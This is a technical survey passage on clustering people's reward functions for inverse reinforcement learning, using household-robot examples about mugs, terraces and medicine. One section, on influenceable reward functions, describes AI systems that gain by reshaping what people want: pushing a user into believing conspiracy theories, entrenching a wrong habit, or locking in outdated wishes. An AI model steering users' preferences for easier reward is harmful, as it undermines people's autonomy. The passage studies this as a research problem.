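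Miller and Harrison think the model finds extra clusters more because of the cluster sizes its prior favors than because the prior's expected number of clusters grows with the number of homes. If 100 homes form two clusters, the prior makes a split into 1 and 99 about 50 times as probable as an even split. When they clustered simulated data from four groups, the posterior samples often contained the four large clusters plus a few tiny ones. They attribute this to using the Dirichlet process to count a fixed number of kinds of household, when it assumes that new kinds will keep appearing forever, and don't consider it a defect of the process itself.

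Many researchers ignore the tiny clusters. Miller and Harrison say it is an open question whether this gives the right number of clusters as the amount of data grows. A household robot that ignored tiny clusters might disregard a person with unusual wishes.

### Learning α, or the number itself

A prior on α can solve the problem in some cases, as Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*. If many homes have produced only one cluster, α is probably small, and a small α makes strays less likely. In the example above, the odds of one stray against none roughly equal the average value of α given that all homes share a cluster. If the prior on α is uniform from 0 to 5, that average is 0.21 after 100 homes and 0.11 after 10,000. The odds keep falling, but only as fast as 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of homes.

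Ascolani and colleagues' general theorem requires completely separated clusters, so that no observation could have come from two of them. Reward clusters never meet this condition under the softmax, because Ana will occasionally put a mug in the high cupboard and Ben will occasionally put one by the kettle. The theorem also assumes that the model describes each cluster perfectly. They expect that even a slight error in that description would make the number of clusters grow without limit.

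The modeller can also use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of clusters. This recovers the true number if the model of each cluster is correct. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the model is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to 0 as the data grow. This happens because the mixture needs more and more clusters to fit a shape that no single cluster can have. In one simulation they drew 99% of the data from two normal distributions and 1% from a distribution with a sharper peak, and the inferred number still rose with the sample size. In a test on mouse brain cells, the method found the accepted number of cell types from 100 cells, and more types as they added cells. They suspect that Dirichlet process mixtures diverge in the same way but don't prove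 it.

A household robot might model the choices in each cluster with a softmax, but people don't follow a softmax exactly. Suppose all households are indifferent between the counter and the cupboard, but each person repeats their previous choice 90% of the time out of habit. The softmax treats the choices as independent, so it predicts that 0.2% of households will make the same choice ten times in a row, when in fact 39% will. A robot that relies on the softmax would conclude that some people strongly prefer the counter and others the cupboard, and would work to keep things where they last happened to be. If it came back a month later, about half of the people who had seemed to prefer the counter would seem to prefer the cupboard.

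Cai and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply here. Ten choices between two places can produce only a limited number of different recordings, and a finite mixture can match their frequencies exactly, so the number of clusters needn't grow without limit. The robot would still find several clusters even though there is only one reward function.

### Accepting a small misfit

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suggest a way to tolerate small errors in the model. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks how probable the exact data are. Their "coarsened" posterior asks how probable it is that the model would produce data close to those observed. For one natural measure of closeness, this roughly amounts to raising the likelihood to a power:

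likelihood^ζ, with ζ = 1 / (1 + n/M).

Here n is the number of observations, and the modeller chooses M according to how large an error to tolerate. The data count as nM/(n + M) observations, which is close to n for small samples but never more than M.

Suppose the members of a known cluster use the counter exactly half the time, and the robot must decide whether another group of homes belongs to that cluster or a new one. It gives the two options equal prior probability. The group uses the counter in 51% of 100,000 choices. Under ordinary inference, the probability that the group belongs to the known cluster is about one in two million, although a difference of one percentage point hardly matters for putting away mugs. To tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, Miller and Dunson would set M to 1,250, which raises the probability to 96%. If the group used the counter 56% of the time,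 the probability with the same M would be under 1%.

In their own test on mixtures, the data came from two skewed groups, but the model used normal distributions. The ordinary posterior favoured more and more clusters as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior stayed at two.

However, raising the likelihood to a power means samplers can no longer use their simple formula for updating each home's cluster label. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) report in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that choosing M also takes dozens of complete sampling runs. They found coarsening robust in many cases, but it failed in some simple ones and has no formal guarantee of correctness.

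### When the wrong number does little harm

*Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) points out that Miller and Harrison's result is about the number of clusters, not their membership. In the example with 100 homes and four choices each, strays turn up in at least half of the posterior samples, but they are rarely the same homes. Counting only single strays, the average home is alone in 0.5% of samples, and one that made the same choice all four times is alone in 1.6%. Strays also have little effect on transfer. The prior probability that the next home belongs to the main cluster is 99/101 with one stray and 100/101 without it.

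A robot should therefore rely on the probability that two particular homes share a cluster rather than on the total number of clusters. Clusters that come from habit are a more serious problem because they are large and would appear in every sample.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if every home is in the right cluster, the reward function inferred for a cluster may be wrong, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Doubling all of Ana's rewards makes her choices more consistent under the softmax, but halving η cancels this exactly. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves her behaviour unchanged, as long as her actions don't affect how long the task lasts.

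Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is harder to notice. Let Φ (phi) be any function that gives each state a number, and let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well. Then

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as R. Entering a state earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the same amount. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms are

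[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything after the first state cancels. The value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same and so do the softmax probabilities.

Shaping becomes a problem when the robot moves to a home with a different layout. Suppose Dev likes to drink his tea on the terrace, and the only way there from the kitchen is through the dining room. He can also stay in the kitchen, which is worth 0. Two reward functions fit his behaviour (ignoring the discount for such a short walk):

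| | Entering the dining room | Reaching the terrace | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With η = 1, the true reward function and the alternative both predict that Dev goes to the terrace 95% of the time. The alternative is a shaped version of the true reward function, with Φ = 3 for the dining room and 0 elsewhere. It adds 3 when he enters the dining room and subtracts 3 when he leaves, which in this layout always means reaching the terrace.

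The robot moves to a new home whose owner wants exactly what Dev wants, and it correctly assigns the home to Dev's cluster. This kitchen has its own door to the terrace. Using the door is worth 4 under the true reward function but only 1 under the alternative, while the old route through the dining room is worth 3 under both. A robot that has learned the alternative therefore carries the tea through the dining room and earns 1 less true reward on every trip.

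Observing a hundred more homes with Dev's layout wouldn't help, because we would learn only that the whole trip is worth 3. How that total is divided between the places depends on the prior. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 favours the alternative over the truth by 4.5 to 1, since the alternative's weights are closer to zero overall. The most probable weights are 1.5 for each place, and with those the robot also goes through the dining room.

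### The variety a cluster needs

A home with a different layout would show which reward function is right. If Dev's terrace door were locked, he would walk into the dining room 27% of the time under the true reward function and 88% under the alternative.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) show that behaviour in as few as two environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. The environments must share the same reward function but have sufficiently different transitions. The results also assume that the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action, and that the environments are ergodic, which roughly means that every state keeps coming up.

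Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the conditions for known behaviour are not enough when a robot has only a limited number of recordings, as any real robot does. If a second home has a direct door to the terrace that is jammed 99 days out of 100, the two homes differ in principle, but the robot might watch for years before it learned anything from the difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different the environments are by the angles between the sets of rewards that each leaves undetermined. They guarantee transfer to any transitions when there are two sufficiently different environments, but only to small changes in the transitions when there is one.

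The robot may also be able to choose where to watch. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. They tested it on random decision problems with 20 states, using 100 demonstrations from ten environments, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments:

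| Where the demonstrations came from | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten, picked at random | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Each of the ten in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Chosen actively from the start | 0.03 | 0.13 |

When the environments were evenly varied, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment. Choosing them carefully helped when some of the ten were largely redundant. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the method often picked mazes whose goals were blocked, because the demonstrator's wandering showed that no other square was worth more than the rest. Dev's locked terrace door is useful for the same reason. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward function, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error in a new environment where that part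 matters. Their tests were small, and the reward functions were weighted sums of known features.

The usefulness of a reward cluster therefore depends on how much its homes differ in layout. The robot may learn no more about the terrace from a hundred identical flats than from one. Joint clustering removes this variety from each cluster, which is another argument against it.

But these results assume that the environments share a reward function, and a clustering robot has to find out whether they do. Suppose Ines has a direct door from her kitchen to the terrace and uses it 73% of the time, so the terrace is worth 1 to her. If the robot merges her with Dev, a reward of 1 for the terrace and 2 for the dining room fits both of them perfectly. With α = 1 and the same normal prior, the probability that they share a reward function approaches 60% and stays there, however long the robot watches.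 The merge is wrong, so the robot infers the wrong reward function for Dev from layouts that seem to settle it. To discover the error, it would have to see Dev himself in another layout.

### Mistaking errors for wishes

Behaviour also depends on how well people act on their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to separate this from the wishes themselves. In a single choice, the softmax depends only on η times the difference in reward. Someone with η = 1 who prefers the kettle to the drawer by 1.5 therefore behaves exactly like someone with η = 3 who prefers it by 0.5, and like someone with η = −1 who prefers the drawer by 1.5 and tends to pick what they like less. The last explanation fits the data equally well, but we reject it as absurd because of what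 we already believe about people.

A change in skill is a more ordinary case. Carla has the same reward function as Ana, in which the kettle's reward is 1.5 higher than the drawer's. With η = 1 she chooses the kettle 82% of the time. After a month of bad sleep her η is 0.3, and she chooses it 61% of the time. If the robot assumes that η is still 1, it will infer a reward difference of only 0.45.

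The model may also put Carla in a new cluster. Suppose Ana's cluster has ten other homes, α = 1, and Carla chooses the kettle 24 times out of 40. If every rate is equally likely in a new cluster, the probability that the model assigns her to one is 76%. The split would be needless because her wishes haven't changed. Katupilla and Lakshminath use the same η for everyone, so their model can explain a difference in skill only as a difference in reward.

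If Carla's η falls equally for everything, the robot will underestimate all her rewards by the same factor. Its best actions will stay the same unless it weighs those rewards against something else, such as the annoyance of a question. An uneven change does more damage. Suppose she also prefers the high cupboard to the drawer for medicine by 1.5, but the medicine boxes look alike, so her η is 1 for mugs and 0.3 for medicine. The robot would infer differences of 1.5 for mugs and 0.45 for medicine. If it had time to put away only one thing, it would move the mug and leave the medicine in the drawer.

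Giving each person their own η would let the robot treat Carla's bad month as a change in skill. But it could then infer her rewards only up to scale, and with a separate η for each kind of object, it couldn't compare her rewards for mugs with those for medicine. The robot needs evidence about her skill that doesn't depend on her wishes. For example, it could ask her to put twenty boxes in places it names and count the mistakes, though people may be more careful during a test than on an ordinary evening.

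## When preferences change with the setting

Carla's reliability changed during her bad month, but her wishes stayed the same. People also want different things in different rooms and at different times of their lives, and a robot may change what they want. CRP models have trouble with these differences and changes because they assume that each context has one fixed reward function and that all contexts in a cluster share exactly the same one.

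### One person in several rooms

Suppose Farah's twenty choices, ten of them for the counter, came from two rooms. In the kitchen she used the counter nine times out of ten, and in the bathroom once out of ten. A robot that treats her home as a single context assumes she wants the same thing in both rooms. As before, it gives a new cluster a probability of 89%, with a reward function that wrongly implies she has no preference in either room.

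If each room is a context, the same choices put the kitchen in cluster A with 96% probability and the bathroom in cluster B with 90% probability. The robot can then reuse two reward functions it already knows, but each context has only half the data. The plain CRP also treats Farah's kitchen as no more closely related to her bathroom than to a stranger's bathroom, although a hierarchical or distance-dependent prior would help.

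Whether to divide homes this way depends on how consistent people are across settings. Psychologists have studied this closely for risk taking. Weber, Blais and Betz reported in 2002 that people aren't consistently cautious or daring across areas such as money, health and recreation. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues looked for a general tendency behind 39 measures of risk taking. According to the University of Basel, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 answered questions about hypothetical risks, made choices for real money and reported risky activities in their daily lives. Six months later, 109 of them repeated the tests.

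Different measures correlated only weakly in this study, with averages of 0.08 to 0.20 within each type of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 between types, according to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*. Even at 0.13, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in another. Yet the researchers found a general factor that accounted for 61% of the explained variance, alongside seven narrower factors for areas such as health, traffic and work. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture* reports that the general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 after six months. A person's average over many settings can therefore be stable even if their behaviour in one setting poorly predicts their behaviour in another.

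Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in a press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the choice tasks clearly don't assess risk preference across situations. This is a difficulty for IRL, which learns from choices. But a household robot would have months of ordinary habits to learn from, and these resemble the reports of daily activities more than they resemble a series of lotteries. Risk taking may also be a poor predictor of where people want their mugs.

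### Wishes that drift

The CRP is exchangeable, so it ignores when each observation happened. Suppose Ana used the counter 90% of the time for ten months, then changed her mind and used it 20% of the time for the last two. If her home is one context, the robot predicts that she will use the counter 78% of the time. If each month is a context, and the robot counts only her own months with α = 1, the prior for next month is 77% for the old reward function, 15% for the current one and 8% for a new one. The robot therefore starts each month expecting her old preferences, although a few of her choices can correct this.

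The sticky hidden Markov model handles abrupt switches like this one. If Ana's habits changed by a few percentage points each month, the model would have to represent the drift as a series of jumps between separate reward functions.

Some evidence about people's preferences remains useful much longer than other evidence. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk taking from 579,114 people. They estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own attitudes, 0.60 for reports of how often they do risky things and 0.25 for choice tasks. Among the reports of behaviour, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The correlation between earlier and later answers fell substantially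 as the time between them grew.

Random error probably doesn't explain all of the low correlations that Frey and colleagues found between types of measure. If a choice task has a reliability of 0.25 and a self-description has 0.61, random error limits the correlation between them to √(0.25 × 0.61) = 0.39, even if both measure the same preference. The observed correlations were much lower. Bagaïni and colleagues also found low agreement between measures, and question whether these capture the same thing.

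### Differences without groups

Some preferences vary gradually from person to person and don't form groups. Suppose households' rates of using the counter are spread evenly between 10% and 90%. With little data, the robot might find two clusters with average rates of 30% and 70%. It would then treat a household with a rate of 49% as a 30% household and its neighbour with 51% as a 70% household, although the two want almost the same thing.

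More data per household wouldn't settle the number of clusters. If a household uses the counter half the time, the rate observed in ten choices has a standard error of 16 percentage points. After 1,000 choices the error is less than 2 points, so the robot can distinguish households that it used to group together. It would keep adding clusters, because each household that fell into a gap between existing ones would look like a new kind. Unlike the earlier examples, where the model overestimated a small true number of clusters, this one has no true number.

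### The wording of a question

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's answer depends only on the rewards of the two options. Suppose Hana has no preference between keeping her old mugs and throwing them out, but she tends to say yes. The robot asks "Shall I keep this one?" about 20 mugs and "Shall I throw this one out?" about 20 others, and she says yes 15 times to each question. She has therefore chosen to keep 15 of the first 20 mugs and 5 of the second 20.

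If the robot treats Hana's two sets of answers as separate contexts, with α = 1 and every rate equally likely in a new cluster, it will assign 98% probability to her having two reward functions. If it asks half the households one way and half the other, it may sort them into two types that differ only in the question they heard. Pooling Hana's answers would show that she is indifferent, but only because the two questions bias her equally in opposite directions.

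The way researchers measure preferences can change their conclusions too. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Choice tasks showed no such link on average, and the results differed widely between tasks. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, participants were cautious on average when choosing between possible gains, but neutral towards risk when choosing between possible losses. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because winning and losing money are different outcomes. A robot that learned about someone's caution only from choices between gains would still tend to overestimate their caution when choosing between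 losses.

### Changes that the robot causes

In the models so far, the robot's actions don't affect what people want. Suppose the robot wrongly merges Ben with Ana and puts his mugs by the kettle. After a few months he gets used to this and starts leaving them there himself. His behaviour now fits Ana's cluster, so the robot becomes more confident in the merge, which does him no harm if judged by his present wishes.

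*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The person's cognitive state θ determines their reward function R_θ. The agent's action a can affect both the next state of the world s′ and the person's next cognitive state θ′, through the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

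In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He values exposure at −100 before this happens and at 100 afterwards. There are at least two ways to add up his rewards:

- real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which judges each step by what he wants at the time
- initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which judges every step by what he wanted at the start.

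If the system exposes Bob at each of ten steps, the real-time total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises real-time reward will turn him into a believer. A system that maximises his initial reward will not expose him. But if he was already a believer when this second system learned his reward function, it will keep exposing him and prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

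A CRP agent can make either mistake. If it updates Ben's cluster every month and plans to maximize whatever reward function he has at the time, it gains by moving him into a cluster that is easy to satisfy. If it keeps his original cluster, it may keep acting on wishes he has outgrown for good reasons.

Better clustering wouldn't settle which reward function should count, and Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state doesn't either. They also show that the same numbers can describe unwelcome influence in one situation and welcome influence in another, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. They compared eight objectives, and each one either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal policy.

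### Recognising a rare preference

Dividing homes by room and month produces many contexts with common preferences and a few with rare ones. Suppose cluster A has 95 contexts, cluster B has 5 and α = 1. The prior probability that the next context belongs to A is 95/101, or 94.1%, compared with 5.0% for B and 1.0% for a new cluster.

The prior odds of A against B are 19 to 1, so B becomes the more likely cluster only when the behaviour observed in a context is more than 19 times as probable under B as under A (4.2 bits of evidence). For odds of 9 to 1 in favour of B, the behaviour must be 171 times as probable (7.4 bits), and for 99 to 1 it must be 1,881 times as probable (10.9 bits). These thresholds depend on the ratio of the cluster sizes, so they are the same for clusters of 950 and 50.

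How many choices this takes depends on how different the clusters are. If members of A use the counter 90% of the time and members of B 20%, each cupboard choice is eight times as probable under B. The table also includes a new cluster, in which every rate is equally likely:

| Cupboard choices in a row | Cluster A | Cluster B | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 68% | 29% | 4% |
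| 2 | 21% | 71% | 7% |
| 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Two choices are enough here, but if the rates were 60% and 40%, a member of B would need about 36 on average to reach even odds with A.

A robot that had to decide after one choice would put every context in A. If 5% of contexts belong to B, it would be right 95% of the time but wrong for every member of B. With two clusters of 50, it would recognise 80% of B's members after one choice. The prior is well calibrated if the robot has seen a representative sample, and it keeps the total number of errors low, but most of them fall on the smaller group. The rule for when to ask a question gives that group some protection, because it takes into account how harmful a wrong merge would be.

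### Rewards that depend on features of the setting

If the robot knows what distinguishes one context from another, it can learn how rewards depend on those features. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, use the reward function

R_c(s) = f(c) · φ(s), with f(c) = cᵀW in the linear version.

The vector c describes the context, φ(s) lists the features of a state, and W is a table of weights that the method learns from all contexts together. For example, the reward for leaving scissors on the counter might rise by 0.5 for each year of the youngest child's age, from −3 at age two to 1 at age ten. The robot would predict a reward of −1 for a home with a six-year-old, even if it had never seen such a home. Under the CRP, the robot could only reuse a known home's reward function or draw a new one from the base distribution.

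Belogolovsky and colleagues also give a limit on the loss when an agent reuses its old policies in a new context without planning again. If actions have the same effects everywhere, the loss is at most

2φ_max / (1 − γ) × (distance to the nearest known context),

where φ_max limits the size of the rewards and the distance is the largest difference in any one context feature. With φ_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.05, the loss is at most 1, on a scale where no policy can be worth more than 10. This assumes that the learned weights are correct.

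They tested the method on 14,591 hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The context consisted of seven features, such as age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. For patients the method hadn't seen, they measured how often it chose the same dose of a blood pressure drug as the doctors, out of five levels:

| Method | Agreement with doctors |
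|---|---|
| Contextual IRL with a neural network for f | 83.7% |
| Copying the doctors' actions directly | 73.1% |
| Contextual IRL with a linear f | 45.2% |

The theoretical guarantees cover the linear version, which performed worst. Agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients would have better outcomes. Belogolovsky and colleagues also didn't compare their method with reward clustering.

*MiCRo* combines clusters with information about the setting. It has a fixed number of reward functions, but their weights depend on the prompt x:

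P(A preferred to B | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) P_k(A preferred to B | x).

A small network called a router produces the weights. In a second stage, the router also takes a description of what the user wants, such as humour or scientific rigour, as input. The training procedure multiplies each weight by the probability its reward function assigned to the user's choice, raised to the power 1/τ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. When τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The router then learns to produce similar weights for similar prompts.

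On RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion, *MiCRo* predicted 82% of choices and a single reward function predicted 66%. Most of this gap seems to come from a weak baseline. A single reward function trained on a large general dataset predicted 80% of the same choices, and *MiCRo* trained on that dataset predicted 81%. When both were trained on HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset, the single reward function predicted 78% and *MiCRo* predicted 81%.

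These last two comparisons test whether the method transfers to criteria from another dataset, but they don't follow the same people across topics. Some of the descriptions were also synthetic, whereas a real user may never say which criterion matters.

### Methods without stable groups

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object to grouping people at all. They argue that groups presuppose stable preferences that carry over from one context to another, whereas real preferences are fluid, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method discards people's identities and learns a weighted set of reward functions, called an ensemble. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

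E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where p* is the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that agree with them.

Suppose 63% of people want mugs by the kettle and 37% want them in the drawer. A single reward function has to favour one place, so its squared error is at least 0.37² = 0.14. Two reward functions, one favouring the kettle with a weight of 60% and the other favouring the drawer with a weight of 40%, reduce the squared error to 0.03² = 0.0009.

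Halpern and colleagues prove that a calibrated ensemble with error ε needs at most on the order of 1/ε reward functions. This is because, if we draw k people's reward functions at random and weight them equally, the expected squared error for a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, where p* is the share of people who prefer the first option. That error is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions are enough for an expected error of 0.01. People's reward functions can't be observed directly, so the researchers train reward functions one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, though the votes in one dataset came from models rather than people.

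This method suits a chatbot that should reflect the range of opinion in a population. It isn't enough for a household robot that must act on Ana's preferences, because the ensemble doesn't indicate which reward function is hers. Many different populations would also produce the same percentages, as in the earlier example with two-way votes.

Poddar and colleagues model individuals without grouping them. Their method uses a few of a person's comparisons to infer a probability distribution over a continuous description of that person, and the description determines the reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* also lets people vary continuously, but it uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next choice from the comparisons. The network's weights don't change for a new person.

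That paper claims that correct adaptation to unfamiliar people is impossible from two-way choices alone. Its proof concerns a simplified transformer that applies one fixed linear formula to the average of a person's choices. If each choice is coded as 1 or −1, the average for a reward difference of d is tanh(d/2), which is 0.46 when d = 1 and 0.96 when d = 4. A linear formula that is correct for a person with d = 1 will therefore estimate 2.1 for a person with d = 4. This limitation comes from the formula rather than the data, because ordinary logistic regression would recover both differences from enough varied choices.

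The proposed remedy is to measure how long people take to decide, since strong preferences usually lead to quicker choices. Under a standard model of decision times,

d = ½ × (average vote) / (average response time),

which removes the distortion. On simulated people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, an older language model, from 69% to 88%. In an experiment where 42 people made risky choices between foods, accuracy for people outside the training group rose from 63% to 71% when the model saw 16 earlier choices. The theory, however, averages response times over many people with the same reward function, and the food experiment likewise combined a few participants into one new "type". The method thus relies on groups after all. A household robot would also have to separate the time Ana spends deciding from the time she spends walking to the cupboard.

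The next table compares the four alternatives on the first four kinds of change. Many of the entries follow from how the methods work and have not been tested experimentally.

| Change | Contextual IRL | *MiCRo* | Calibrated ensemble | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rooms | Works if the features identify the room | Works if the prompt identifies the room | Captures disagreement in each room, but not one person's wishes | Needs examples from the right room |
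| Drift | Needs time as a feature | Needs new training for the router | Needs new votes | Can follow drift if it uses recent examples |
| No groups | Suits gradual variation | Blends a fixed number of reward functions | Approximates the population with a few reward functions | Suits gradual variation |
| Wording | Can predict its effect if wording is a feature | Can predict its effect if wording is in the prompt | Reproduces the bias in the votes | Reproduces the bias in the examples |

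None of the four addresses changes that the robot causes. In contextual IRL, for example, the context is a fixed description that the agent's actions can't alter. Even when a method predicts how wording affects an answer, someone still has to decide which answer reflects what the person wants.

### Where clusters remain the better choice

Clusters are more useful when people differ for reasons that the robot can't measure. Ana and Ben might have the same number of children, floor plan and income. Contextual IRL would predict the same reward function for both, even if their behaviour clearly differed. A robot that used clusters could tell them apart after two or three choices.

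Clustering also requires fewer contexts if the groups are real. The sepsis test had about 8,750 patient records for training, while a household robot may have visited twenty homes. With only twenty homes, almost any feature could appear to predict where the mugs go. A short list of reward functions is also easier for people to inspect, which matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons. The CRP gives a probability that a context is unlike any the robot has seen, which the robot can use to decide whether to ask.

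None of the experiments described so far tests CRP reward clustering on the same people in several real settings, though a wider search might find one. The closest experiments either recorded each person in only one setting, like the *Mario Bros* test, or used rewards set by the experimenters, like Franklin and Frank's.

For chatbots, researchers could try such a test on PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It links the ratings in 8,011 conversations to about 1,500 individuals and covers both controversial and everyday topics. Halpern and colleagues used some of its prompts, but not the ratings. Treating each conversation as a context would show whether a cluster inferred from one topic predicts the same person's choices on another. But with only about five conversations per person, the prior would strongly influence many of the cluster assignments.
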